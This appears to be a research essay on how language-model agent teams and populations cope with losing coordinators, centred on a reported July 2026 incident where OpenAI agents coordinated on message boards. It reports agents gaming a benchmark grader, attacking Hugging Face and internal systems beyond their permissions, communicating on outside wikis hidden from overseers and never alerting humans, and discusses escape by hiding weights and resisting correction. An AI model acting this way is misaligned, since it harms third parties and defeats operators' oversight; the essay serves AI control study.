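Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared three types of team after sabotaging one member of each. In a linear team, work passes down a line, for example from an analyst to a coder to a tester. In a flat team, all the agents talk to each other. In a hierarchical team, one agent is above others that also talk among themselves, such as a judge above two debaters. The researchers tested two existing systems of each type, with two to five agents, on programming, math, translation and judging texts.

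They introduced faults in two ways. One was to rewrite an agent's instructions so that it did its job but slipped in errors that were hard to spot. The other was to intercept the agent's messages and, by default, corrupt a fifth of the lines in each. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 5.5% in hierarchical teams. (The article's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods.)

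This is weaker evidence for having a center than it looks, because the saboteur in the hierarchical teams was never the agent at the top. It was a debater or a problem solver, so an agent above it could compare its work with another agent's. When Huang and colleagues corrupted the agent that hands out tasks in one linear and one flat team, programming scores were four to five points lower than when they corrupted the agent that did the work.

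Agents can also check each other's work without a coordinator. In one linear team, a corrupted coding agent cut the programming score from 76 to 43. Telling every agent to challenge what it received brought the score back to 71.

A tester may build on bad code from a faulty coder, but if the coder is missing, the other agents can notice that no code arrived and perhaps fix the problem. Lost messages are more like a missing agent than a faulty one, and in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), flat teams' success rate was 67 percentage points higher than that of hierarchical teams when messages were lost. In the same paper, which also covers corrupted messages, flat teams completed 53% of their tasks, while linear and hierarchical teams completed about 3%.

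The flat teams had a second route for evidence, and team structure hardly mattered when a fault occurred before the evidence reached that route. The flat teams' advantage might therefore come from the second route rather than from the lack of a coordinator. If so, a hierarchy with a second route would do as well as a flat team.

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) had language-model agents defend an area against intruders that were also language-model agents. Intruders got in during 32% of episodes when a commander assigned the defenders, 29% when each defender acted alone, and 15% when the defenders used an auction to decide who would pursue whom. Bursts of lost messages, false reports and short radio range each made the commander's team 10 to 18 points worse, and the auction team at most five points worse. The auction team had no commander, but its designers had given it a procedure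 for resolving conflicts, which the independent defenders lacked.

Malicious agents can still sabotage a team that has no coordinator. In *DecArena* (2026), agents passed requests along a network until they reached one that could fulfill them. When the researchers added agents that deliberately misdirected requests, the success rate fell from 53.7% to 3.2%. The damage depended on where these agents were in the network.

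### Removing the coordinator

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they stop the coordinator of a language-model team partway through a task and observe what the other agents do next. The closest experiments remove the coordinator before the work begins, remove a different kind of central agent, or use a different kind of software.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, removed agents from teams running GPT-5.4, which had four or five workers and sometimes a coordinator. Teams that lost their coordinator scored low or zero, even hybrid teams, whose workers could talk to each other. But these systems relied on the coordinator to assign the work and assemble the answer, so the test partly measured whether the software could run without it. Programming teams did similarly badly when they lost their coder, which gave no orders. As in the Dutch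 cannabis networks, a specialist could be as hard to do without as a coordinator.

Lu and colleagues also had language models predict how teams would do after losing members. On the Minecraft tasks, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the models predicted success for teams that failed. Removing members and testing the team is therefore more reliable than asking a model how the team would do.

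Dochkina's result suggests the opposite. After a group of 32 lost a "hub agent", the quality of its work recovered within one iteration, just as it did after the loss of a random agent. Every agent in this group was linked to every other, so the hub had no more links than the rest, and it is unclear what made it central. Each iteration also seems to have been a new task. If so, the group recovered by its next task but may not have saved the one it was working on.

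In systems that don't use language models, engineers have long kept a spare coordinator in case one fails. *SWARM+* (2026) describes a system for distributing computing jobs, which researchers tested by killing a coordinator 60 seconds into a run. Each group had standby coordinators, and the system recovered the jobs that were on their way to the lost coordinator, though some may not have finished before the experiment ended. Planning a long project is harder to hand over than a list of jobs, because a successor also has to know the reasons behind the plan.

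A team can replace a lost coordinator even without a standby. *PANDA* (2026) sets out a procedure for teams in which any agent may crash. If another member has the same abilities, it takes over the unfinished work. Otherwise, the agent that noticed the crash searches its list of outside agents for a replacement and, if it finds none, broadcasts a request. Price thought that secrecy keeps terrorist leaders from writing such routines down, but an agent team can include them in the program that every member runs.

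The successor may not need to be especially capable either. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in teams doing web research. With all three companies' models, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong coordinator. With Anthropic's models, the team with strong workers and a weak coordinator also beat a team of only strong models, 42% to 32%. If this holds for other tasks, a coordinator resembles Price's commander with able deputies, who is important but still a poor target.

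A coordinator can also be the weakest part of a team. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) traces most of the failures in four systems, including 79% in one of them, to the coordinator, which ran on the older GPT-4o. It often lost track of the task or failed to reconcile conflicting reports. These systems needed a coordinator to work, but a better one would have helped more than any change to the workers.

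### Reaching agreement as the group grows

Without a leader, a group needs another way to settle on a common decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave agents an easy version of this problem. The agents had to agree on a number, all of them could communicate with one another, and none had a reason to prefer one number over another. They often failed even without saboteurs, and larger groups failed more often. When they failed, they usually ran out of time or stalled, and less often settled on a bad number.

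Mathematicians have shown that a suitable procedure leads to agreement as long as saboteurs make up less than a third of the group. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that language-model agents could fail well within that limit. The groups could have succeeded without a leader, but they needed a better procedure than the one they came up with. These failures are therefore stronger evidence about the agents than about the lack of a leader.

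Better models also help a great deal. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), groups of 36 agents running open models reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6%. Groups running ChatGPT 5.6-sol did so in 129 of 180, or 71%. ChatGPT did not play under every condition, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. But in one type of network, it reached consensus 30 times under conditions where the open models never did. In another, it reached consensus 18 times when neighbors could exchange messages, but never when they couldn't. Agents running a strong model may therefore still need to exchange messages if they have no leader.

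Some of the decline with group size is simple arithmetic. If each agent independently gives the right answer 99% of the time, five agents all give it in 95% of cases, but 100 agents do so in only 37%. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tests groups of up to 100 agents that each hold part of the information. In one task that failed because the agents didn't all agree, 97 of the 100 gave the same answer, so a simple vote would have settled the matter. In another task, 100 agents gave 12 different answers, which looks more like real confusion.

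Agreement can also make a group easier to manipulate. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) examines how many dissenting agents it takes to overturn a convention that a population has already adopted. It never took more dissenters at the hubs than at random positions, and it took the most at poorly connected positions. Based on network models, the recommended way to break up a network is to remove its hubs, but an attacker who wants to redirect an agent population could gain more by taking them over.

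### Leaders that nobody appointed

Equal agents sometimes produce a coordinator by themselves. In one Silo-Bench run, five agents all sent their results to the same member, which calculated the answer and sent it back to the rest. A similar hierarchy emerged on a larger scale in July 2026, and *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes it as real but fragile.

Lasting leaders seem to be rare, though. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) examines 707 runs in which agents running Qwen3.8-27B shared a forum and had no assigned roles. In 149 of the runs, agents gave at least eight instructions to teammates by name. Of those, only five had one agent who gave most of the instructions throughout the run. All five involved small teams trying to find the hidden source of groundwater pollution. Each agent could submit an answer only once every two minutes, which gave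 the team a reason to have someone allocate the submissions.

In one of these runs, which the researchers read in full, an agent in a team of five organized the others for about five hours. It divided the work, set rules, settled disputes and gave 31 of the 56 instructions addressed to teammates by name. The team's best score rose from 60.3 when this agent took charge to 67.9 when it last posted, and reached 73.05 after that.

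This is the closest case to losing a leader partway through a task, and the team evidently kept making progress. But a best score can only rise or stay the same, so it would not show a period of confusion. The team could also still read everything the leader had written, including its rules and its division of the work. The team's final score ranked fourth among ten five-agent runs, so there is little sign that having a leader helped.

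Choosing a leader can help when the agents' interests conflict. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) scores simulated groups on their members' total welfare. The average score was 206 with elected leaders, 166 with fixed leaders and 129 with no leader. Groups with elected leaders survived in 93% of runs, compared with 53% for groups with fixed leaders. The leader's character mattered more than the method of selection. Groups with a fixed leader who had a competitive personality scored 100 and none survived, so they would have been better off with no leader. As with militant groups, the effect of removing a leader depends on how the leader used the position.

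### What these experiments leave out

Most of the teams had fewer than ten members. Dochkina tested up to 256 agents but gave the largest groups the simplest tasks. With 256 agents, about 45% did nothing, and the results were no better than with 64. This makes it hard to judge whether 256 busy agents could stay organized without a coordinator.

The tasks were also mostly short. Kim and colleagues allowed each team an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, or only a few pages of text. In so little time, agents can't build up the knowledge of past decisions that makes a longtime coordinator hard to replace. The models are also getting old. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and ChatGPT 5.6-sol's success at reaching consensus suggests that findings about weaker models can become outdated quickly.

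Nearly all the teams were cooperative, and their designers supplied the computers and some way to communicate. A few experiments included saboteurs or intruders, but no opponent looked for the coordinator, removed it and then went after its successor. The experiments therefore show how well teams perform with and without a coordinator, but provide almost no evidence about how quickly a team can replace one under attack. Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources. They could stop the coordinator at a random moment, stop an ordinary worker at the same moment in a matching run, and measure how long each team takes to resume useful work. They could then remove every successor as soon as it started giving instructions, and see whether the team eventually stopped producing leaders or became able to work without one.

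## How OpenAI's agents organized themselves in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI organized themselves while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In most experiments with agent teams, by contrast, researchers decide how a handful of agents will work together.

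The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, along with a copy of the board. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day.

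The agents had a strong reason to cooperate, because many of them had impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and worked out the answers within hours, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had found them. A way to fool the grader would therefore help everyone, whatever their task. The agents spent days trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include, and apparently none of them found out that it was missing.

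About 95% of the agents ran the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first known note asking other agents for help |
| July 4–6 | Agents overload an internal service that supplies software packages; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the board they kept there |
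| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its tests |
| July 8 | Agents start two new boards, and the second becomes the main one |
| July 9 | The main board's founder hands its work to another agent |
| July 11 | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 12 | Many agents stop at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| July 19 | Agents running a different model use material that earlier agents left behind; OpenAI notices and begins shutting the tests down |

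### From a request for help to a division of labor

The main board began with a request for help from an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 did not realize it had inspired the others and thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could work longer. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects and let it take over the research. Unlike the terrorist leaders Price described, the founder had no position to protect from a deputy, and its run would soon end.

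The successor decided early on to delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. It also appointed recruiters for experiments that an agent would have had no reason to try alone. An agent could learn how the grading worked only by handing in its work, which ended its run, so it couldn't use what it learned. But it could arrange for a message to reach the board afterward. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer, sometimes pressing them hard. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated to end its run but agreed after others told it to sacrifice itself.

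Nobody could impose rules on the board, so new habits spread only when other agents copied them. On July 9, an agent created and announced a personal mailbox, a separate place for messages addressed to it, but no other agent ever used that mailbox. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea because the main list had grown too long, and its mailbox slowly began to receive messages. Another agent set one up about eight hours after that, and seven minutes later somebody copied the idea. By the end of July 13, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

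Agents also agreed on a few commands. "Hold" was a request to wait, and "veto" blocked a plan. Only the "owner" of a shared file or tool was allowed to change it. In one team, a file that everyone needed disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and put its copy in place. The owner later returned and thanked it. The team had improvised a way to replace a missing member without a decision from anyone in charge.

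### How much the coordinator controlled

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. An equal share for each of the 1,200 agents would have been less than 0.1%, so the successor was clearly a hub, but other agents sent most of the assignments. The successor's share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, as other coordinators became more active.

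The successor also influenced agents it did not message directly. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received an assignment from the successor, either directly or through others. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. It is also hard to tell from one assignment how an agent spent the rest of its time.

The idea of attacking Hugging Face came from the founder, which asked on the board on July 9 whether anyone had access to the site. The successor gave this little priority and did not lead the attack. Another agent took up the search and made a breakthrough on July 11. A third agent then dropped its own project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organize the work. The agent that made the next breakthrough, that afternoon, became one of the attack's main coordinators. Nobody had to appoint it, because it had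 shown that it knew something the others needed.

More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part in the attack, most of them apparently without orders. The investigators had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the grader, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor and 21 mentioned helping other agents (an agent could have several reasons). The agents read the same news and reached the same conclusion, much as Beam had expected of his cells, and having the same weights probably made this easier. Unlike those cells, they learned of the opportunity from each other, within hours.

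The board's content also suggests that the agents used it more to share information than to give orders. Of the messages and files that the investigators could classify, about half contained information or ideas, a quarter were questions or requests, and only 5% concerned coordination, such as assigning a task or asking others to wait. The 5% figure is probably too low, because the investigators sorted messages mainly by their opening words and so counted an assignment as information if it began as a reply.

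All these estimates come from an investigation in which Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had time to read only a small part of the material themselves. They left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and warn that Sol may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They ran one search for team structures but had no time to study most of the results.

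The investigators also nearly missed the coordinator. In the first two stages of their work, they had only about 285 transcripts, which contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and they took "PHASEONE" for a phase of some large project. They learned that it was an agent's name only when OpenAI gave them a nearly complete set. Police who map a network from arrest records also work from incomplete data, and they seldom receive the rest.

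### Ignored holds and false names

The successor complained of too many duplicate efforts, but its assignments did not end them. Agents also ignored requests to wait. One agent asked others to hold off, then found that somebody had changed a job it was about to run, and the job would have done the wrong thing. In another case, agents sharing a channel with another team ignored its requests to pause and blocked its work. Agents that disregarded a command on the board faced no penalty beyond an angry message.

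Commands worked when other agents chose to respect them. OpenAI reports that when a coordinator of the attack asked everyone to wait while it prepared its next step, the others held back. One agent planned to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan because it considered the email a form of manipulation, and the first agent dropped the plan.

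But the same habits could make an agent less careful. One agent had stopped because it doubted it was allowed to attack a real company's systems. Another agent, with no more authority, wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and went ahead. Another time, an agent announced a risky plan and promised to wait for a veto, but when nobody answered within about 40 seconds, it went ahead.

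Some agents recognized the attack as wrong and refused to join, but neither they nor anyone else on the board could call it off. A few sabotaged other agents' work to stop the transfer of private data. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

Because any agent could post under any name, a reader could not be sure who had given a command. On the morning of July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action. Soon afterward, a coordinator announced that it would sign its important messages cryptographically. To do this, an agent publishes a key that others can use to check that later messages come from the same sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

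Signatures could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had been honest about its name or deserved to be obeyed. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature. Still, the agents had found a defense against impostors within hours, without a leader who could order everyone to use it.

### What followed each loss

OpenAI rebuilt the package service on July 6 because of a security breach, and the rebuild erased the agents' message board as a side effect. Agents soon replaced the board, using what Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) calls a completely different mechanism. The first message on a new board appeared about 63 hours after the rebuild, but the tests were paused for much of that time, so there were no agents to write one. The first known runs after the rebuild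 began on the evening of July 7, about 19 hours before that message.

The agents that started the new boards belonged to new runs, and the founder of the main board knew nothing of the earlier runs. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the internal model while agents were using the old board, so the model's weights may have retained the habit of looking for other agents. It is hard to say how much the loss of the erased messages set the agents back, because OpenAI had also closed some of the security holes and withdrawn stolen credentials, and those measures could have caused any delay instead. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

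The founder's handover on July 9 was a much less abrupt loss. The founder was still running that afternoon and tested another agent's discovery, so the successor could have asked it questions for several hours. Larger and better organized projects followed. The notes the successor received presumably helped, but the successor also had a far bigger budget, and OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11. Without a similar agent that received no notes, nobody can tell how much the handover contributed.

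#### The stop on July 12

The nearest thing to a decapitation came at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. All 11 agents that an AI analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the Hugging Face attack were gone by early that morning. The investigators don't know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been expecting a common deadline. OpenAI can hardly have intended to remove the attack's leaders, because it took a week to realize that its agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

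Activity on the board fell sharply, but the attack continued. OpenAI's table of key events has 13 entries about Hugging Face from July 10 until the stop and ten from the next day and a half, including the copying of source code. The table lists only notable events, so it doesn't measure effort. Even so, agents could evidently do serious damage without the main coordinators, presumably because they still had the access and tools that others had shared.

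The agents also found new leadership. When one agent introduced signed messages on July 13, about 30 hours after the stop, it was already an important coordinator. It may have taken on that role much earlier, but the investigators did not trace when. Its main project was a renewed attack on OpenAI's own package service. Its part in what remained of the Hugging Face attack is less certain.

The loss of the coordinators does not by itself explain the decline. The stop also removed many ordinary agents, from two batches that had started at different times. The attack had produced nothing useful about the grader, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue, and on July 13 Hugging Face cut off their access. The board might have become just as quiet if it had lost half its members at random.

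#### Agents that found the old board

The board remained readable after most of its writers had stopped posting. From July 14 to 19, it received only about 390 messages that the investigators could classify, compared with about 70,000 in the preceding days, along with nearly 700 files and some 6,600 entries that they could not classify. But a later set of agents found the board and copied its earlier users' practice of signing messages.

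On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. The two groups had never worked together, and OpenAI had trained the second model differently in the later stages. Like the Terrorgram publications, the material was still useful without its authors. However, it may only have saved time, because earlier agents had twice obtained such access without it.

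### The German wiki and Moltbook

OpenAI's agents had also used a message board outside the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they spent about two months on DseWiki, a largely dormant programming wiki that anyone could edit. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, which exchanged advice on cheating in tests. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and the company confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it.

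When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent told the others where to find a backup page, so the conversation continued. It stopped abruptly on June 22, after visitors with ties to OpenAI looked at the site. The Nightingale researchers infer that OpenAI's employees noticed the agents and shut them down.

That is plausible, and it would mean that the population coped with losing its pages but not with its operator's intervention. But the visits show only that somebody looked. The runs might have been about to end anyway, and the deletions may have made the site less useful. OpenAI has not disclosed when it learned of the activity.

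The agents may also have kept communicating after one site went silent. Some of OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages on the internal board on June 26. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most finds consist of a handful of posts. Much of this is unconfirmed, and for most sites nobody knows which company's agents were involved.

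Wijk and colleagues did not examine the wiki. OpenAI limited their investigation to June 26 through July 13, after the wiki had gone quiet. Nolan quotes critics, including the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who said these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible.

Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents, shows that a large population with a shared channel does not necessarily become organized. It briefly drew a lot of attention but led to little joint work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* notes the resemblance to OpenAI's message board but calls the Moltbook craze "mostly a hoax". If so, it is unclear how many agents even took part on their own initiative.

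The difference probably comes from what the agents needed from each other. On OpenAI's board, hundreds of agents faced the same obstacle, and a method one of them discovered could help the rest. Moltbook's users had no common task, so a post might be amusing without giving anyone a reason to divide up work. The comparison can't establish this, because the two groups also differed in their models, tools and the time they had.

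### How the operator stopped everything

OpenAI ended the activity in July without needing to find the coordinators. On July 19, after an alert about unusual activity, its staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The next day, they blocked new ones and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By July 23, the company reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the internal model that had driven the attack.

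No agent could prevent this or start again elsewhere. The agents had taken control of machines at other companies, but the models ran on OpenAI's computers, and each agent could work only until its budget ran out. They never had to pay for computing power or keep themselves running without their operator. Their record therefore provides good evidence of how quickly agents can organize, but little evidence of how long such an organization could support itself.

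OpenAI had this control but was slow to use it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On June 27, staff investigating a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run. The general shutdown began more than three weeks later. It missed a little-used version of the internal model, which OpenAI found and shut down on July 29.

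## Which findings about human groups carry over to AI agents

Governments have trouble destroying militant groups that can replace their leaders or never had any. AI agents can do without a leader more easily than people can, so a population of them should be even harder to destroy. But the research behind this argument is on people, who can't be copied. A finding that depends on that fact may not hold for software, or the opposite may be true, so each premise of the argument needs its own test.

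### Succession

As far as skill goes, agents with the same weights don't meet Price's condition that a successor must be hard to find. Any copy that can read the coordinator's plans and records can do the coordinator's job, much as a new agent took over from the founder of the main message board in July 2026.

A coordinator may also hold things that are harder to pass on. An agent can easily copy its notes, but only before someone stops it. It can copy a password too, but every copy becomes useless when the account's owner changes the password. Copying an agent doesn't copy its money, so if an agent with $500 makes nine copies of itself and splits the money equally, each of the ten has $50. A defender who can't remove every potential coordinator might still be able to exhaust the supply of working passwords or cash.

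Accounts that require proof of identity may be the hardest to replace. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) listed identity checks among the few remaining obstacles to AI systems copying themselves without help, and the 2026 tests did not settle whether agents can get past them. If they can't, the member of a population that is hardest to replace may be a person who opened an account for it.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical form of succession that no human group could manage. An AI system that expects defeat hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a small program that reads the news. When the authorities relax their emergency measures, the program reassembles the model and restarts it with the lessons of the failed attempt. The system would need access to a great many devices and would run very slowly, and no one has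 observed a system doing this. The closest human equivalent is the publications a defunct movement leaves behind, which can revive it only if someone reads them and agrees with them.

Copying only reproduces the agent that already exists. An AI trying to build a more capable successor would face a problem a little like that of the leaders who feared their own deputies. *Evolutionary AI Control*, by Cadotte (2026), cites a 2013 analysis by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff of why a formal system has difficulty showing that an equally strong successor is trustworthy. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum essay, argues that in practice an AI with goals its developers did not intend would have to work out secretly how to give those goals to a new model. A population that can't do this has reason to keep copying the old model, and it will fall behind as companies release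 better ones.

### Shared weights as unity and as weakness

Beam relied on a shared outlook to make scattered cells act alike, and copies of one model share an outlook more fully than people can. If two copies lose contact, each can guess where the other will leave a message by considering where it would leave one itself.

Identical reasoning helps when all the copies of an agent should do the same thing, but it hurts when they need to do different things. Suppose ten copies must divide ten jobs without communicating. If they reason identically, they all choose the same job. If each picks at random, they cover six or seven jobs on average. Dochkina's agents had this problem when they chose their roles at the same time. Numbering the copies in advance would solve it, but someone would have to assign the numbers.

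Agents with the same weights can act differently. Nearly all the agents on OpenAI's message board ran the same model, yet some refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. They had different tasks and notes, and had read different messages.

Copies of a model may be united, but they also share its flaws. Suppose a trick has an even chance of fooling any given model. Against 100 agents, each running a different, unrelated model, it would fool about 50, and the chance of it fooling all 100 is practically zero. Against 100 identical copies in the same situation, the average is still 50, but the trick has a one-in-two chance of fooling all of them. An informer who betrays one cell of a human movement does not gain a similar ability to compromise the others. Real copies with different notes would fall somewhere between these extremes, and researchers do not appear to have measured where.

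Defenders can also rehearse against a population that runs on open weights, because they can download the same model and try many approaches on it in private. The Peruvian police could not rehearse on Guzmán in this way. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, propose a way to study autonomous cyberweapons that have escaped their makers' control, even without a public copy of the model. Decoy machines would lure such a weapon into installing parts of its model where researchers could study it.

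### Goal drift among copies

Militant groups that lose a leader may split because people change their minds and commanders disagree. An AI agent's weights don't change without further training, so copies of an agent diverge through what each one adds to its notes, instructions and tools. Researchers use the term "goal drift" when an agent's behavior moves away from the goal in its original instructions.

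*Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, concludes that agents drift mainly by continuing the pattern in front of them. The researchers tested whether agents drift simply because those instructions recede into the past, using runs where the agent's goal changed partway through. When they replaced the whole first phase with a message that repeated one meaningless token, the agents drifted less, even though the original instruction was still far back. When they kept the back-and-forth exchange but replaced the agent's replies with random sentences, the agents drifted more.

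The record of an agent's past behavior may cause drift, and a successor has to read that record. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) had agents run a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximize profit. Recent models kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they continued from the records of weaker agents that had already drifted, they often adopted the drift and failed to correct it. The notes that make succession easy among agents can therefore also pass on a predecessor's mistakes, whereas a human deputy who takes over from a confused leader has other memories to compare with the files.

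These experiments followed single agents through fairly short simulations, so they can't show how far separate copies would diverge over months. Selection could add to the divergence. Suppose 100 agents double every week, except for one altered agent that spends less time on its task and triples instead. After ten weeks, its lineage has grown from 1% to 37% of the population, although no agent has changed its behavior. Cadotte proves a version of this result, in which a population's average rate of unauthorized copying can rise above a safe limit while every agent's own rate stays fixed. Cadotte doesn't claim that agents outside laboratories have begun to evolve this way, and says it is uncertain when they will.

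A split does not always weaken a population of agents. Groups with different goals may compete for the same machines and passwords, as drug cartels compete for routes. But Cadotte shows that two lines of agents that would each die out alone can grow without limit if each helps the other reproduce. An agent whose goals never drift is not necessarily safer either. *Inherited Goal Drift* warns that it may also resist correction. If it did, nobody could call it off once its operator was gone.

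### Telling a true update from a false one

A member of an isolated cell usually has time to judge a leaflet. An agent may instead receive a program to run, and it can't easily tell whether the sender is another copy of itself or a defender trying to get every copy to install a trap. Dubber and Lazar recommend research into such traps, which would feed an escaped agent corrupted data or false control messages until it worked badly.

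Agents can check some messages without knowing who wrote them. They can test a file-reading tool on a spare machine, for example, though a tool that works may still hide something harmful. They can't test a change of plan this way, or a warning that the police are watching a channel. A recognized author therefore matters more for warnings and orders than for tools, and leaderless populations lack one.

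The signed messages of July 2026 solved part of this problem. But if a whole population agrees in advance to obey one signing key, that key becomes a center. A thief who copies it can command every agent. If its holder stops operating before passing it on, nobody can issue an update the agents will accept.

The agents could spread this risk by using five keys and requiring three of them for any update. If each key has a 10% chance of theft, a thief gains control in fewer than 1% of cases instead of 10%. This assumes the thefts are independent. Five key holders with the same model weights might all fall for the same trick, which would bring the risk back to about 10%.

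The Internet shows how a decentralized network can acquire a center this way. Its member networks exchange routing information, and the original system relies largely on trust. A more secure version requires certificates, which ultimately depend on five regional registries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) notes that anyone who obtained the registries' keys could forge routes, and that a central authority could make other networks reject the largest providers. So far this weakness is mostly theoretical, because few networks use the more secure version.

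A population could also refuse all updates. It would then be immune to forged orders, but each agent would have to discover every improvement for itself.

### Martyrs, fear and recruits

Grief over a leader's death can bring a group recruits, though the evidence for this is mixed. This effect has no obvious counterpart among AI agents. The logs of stopped agents may help other agents learn how agents get caught, but the usefulness of that information doesn't depend on grief.

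Deterrence might carry over to AI agents. Gruetzemacher argues that credible plans for containing a rogue AI would make a takeover look riskier to a system considering one. This would work only on a system that plans far ahead and has something to lose. The agents that volunteered to end their runs in July apparently put little weight on continuing, though they would have stopped soon anyway. Gruetzemacher also points out that a system that expects to be replaced soon may take large risks, so threatening to shut it down could make a takeover attempt more likely.

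Militant leaders in Pakistan stopped using their phones for fear of drone strikes. Defenders could make a population of AI agents quieter without frightening any of them, because if monitoring catches the agents that send the most messages, those that send few will survive. Cadotte compares this with antibiotics, which can kill the vulnerable bacteria in an infection and leave resistant ones to cause another. The surviving agents would be harder to find, but if they are quiet because they send each other fewer messages, they would also be worse at working together.

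The findings on recruitment carry over best. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts an agent as a new member of a population once it takes part and can help add others. It may be a fresh copy or an agent that was already running for another purpose, like those that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents needed only a problem in common with the others, not a grievance. Popular support, which Jordan considers very important for militants, therefore matters less for AI agents than the number with the same problem that an operator launches within reach of each other. An operator can reduce that number by keeping them apart.

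### Three populations and three removals

The differences are easier to see in an example with three populations of 100 agents. Each population has one coordinator and one message board, and every agent keeps its own copy of the plan.

- The callers are small programs that send every question to one company's model.
- The owners run their own copies of an open-weight model on machines rented from 20 hosting companies, with five agents at each.
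- The specialists rent machines in the same way, but each has its own job and tools, and only one of them can pay the bills.

The table shows the likely result of removing the coordinator, the board or one supplier of computing. That supplier is the model company for the callers and a single hosting company for the others.

| Removed | Callers | Owners | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | A short pause until another agent takes over | A short pause until another agent takes over | A longer pause, and the successor's old job is vacant |
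| Message board | Agents continue alone and repeat each other's work | The same, but copies may guess where to meet again | Work stops wherever one job needs the results of another |
| One supplier of computing | All 100 stop | Five stop | Five stop, with a 5% chance that one is the agent that pays |

AI agents that call a company's model keep their files if the company stops serving them. If copies of those files are stored elsewhere and someone restarts the agents with another company's model, they can continue, though with different dispositions. The first company also has to distinguish the agents from its ordinary customers before it can refuse them service.

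The owners have no single supplier, so a defender needs the help of all 20 hosting companies. If each has a 90% chance of finding its five agents, the chance that all 20 succeed is only about 12%, and on average ten agents survive. Whether ten are enough to rebuild depends on how quickly those agents can add new machines.

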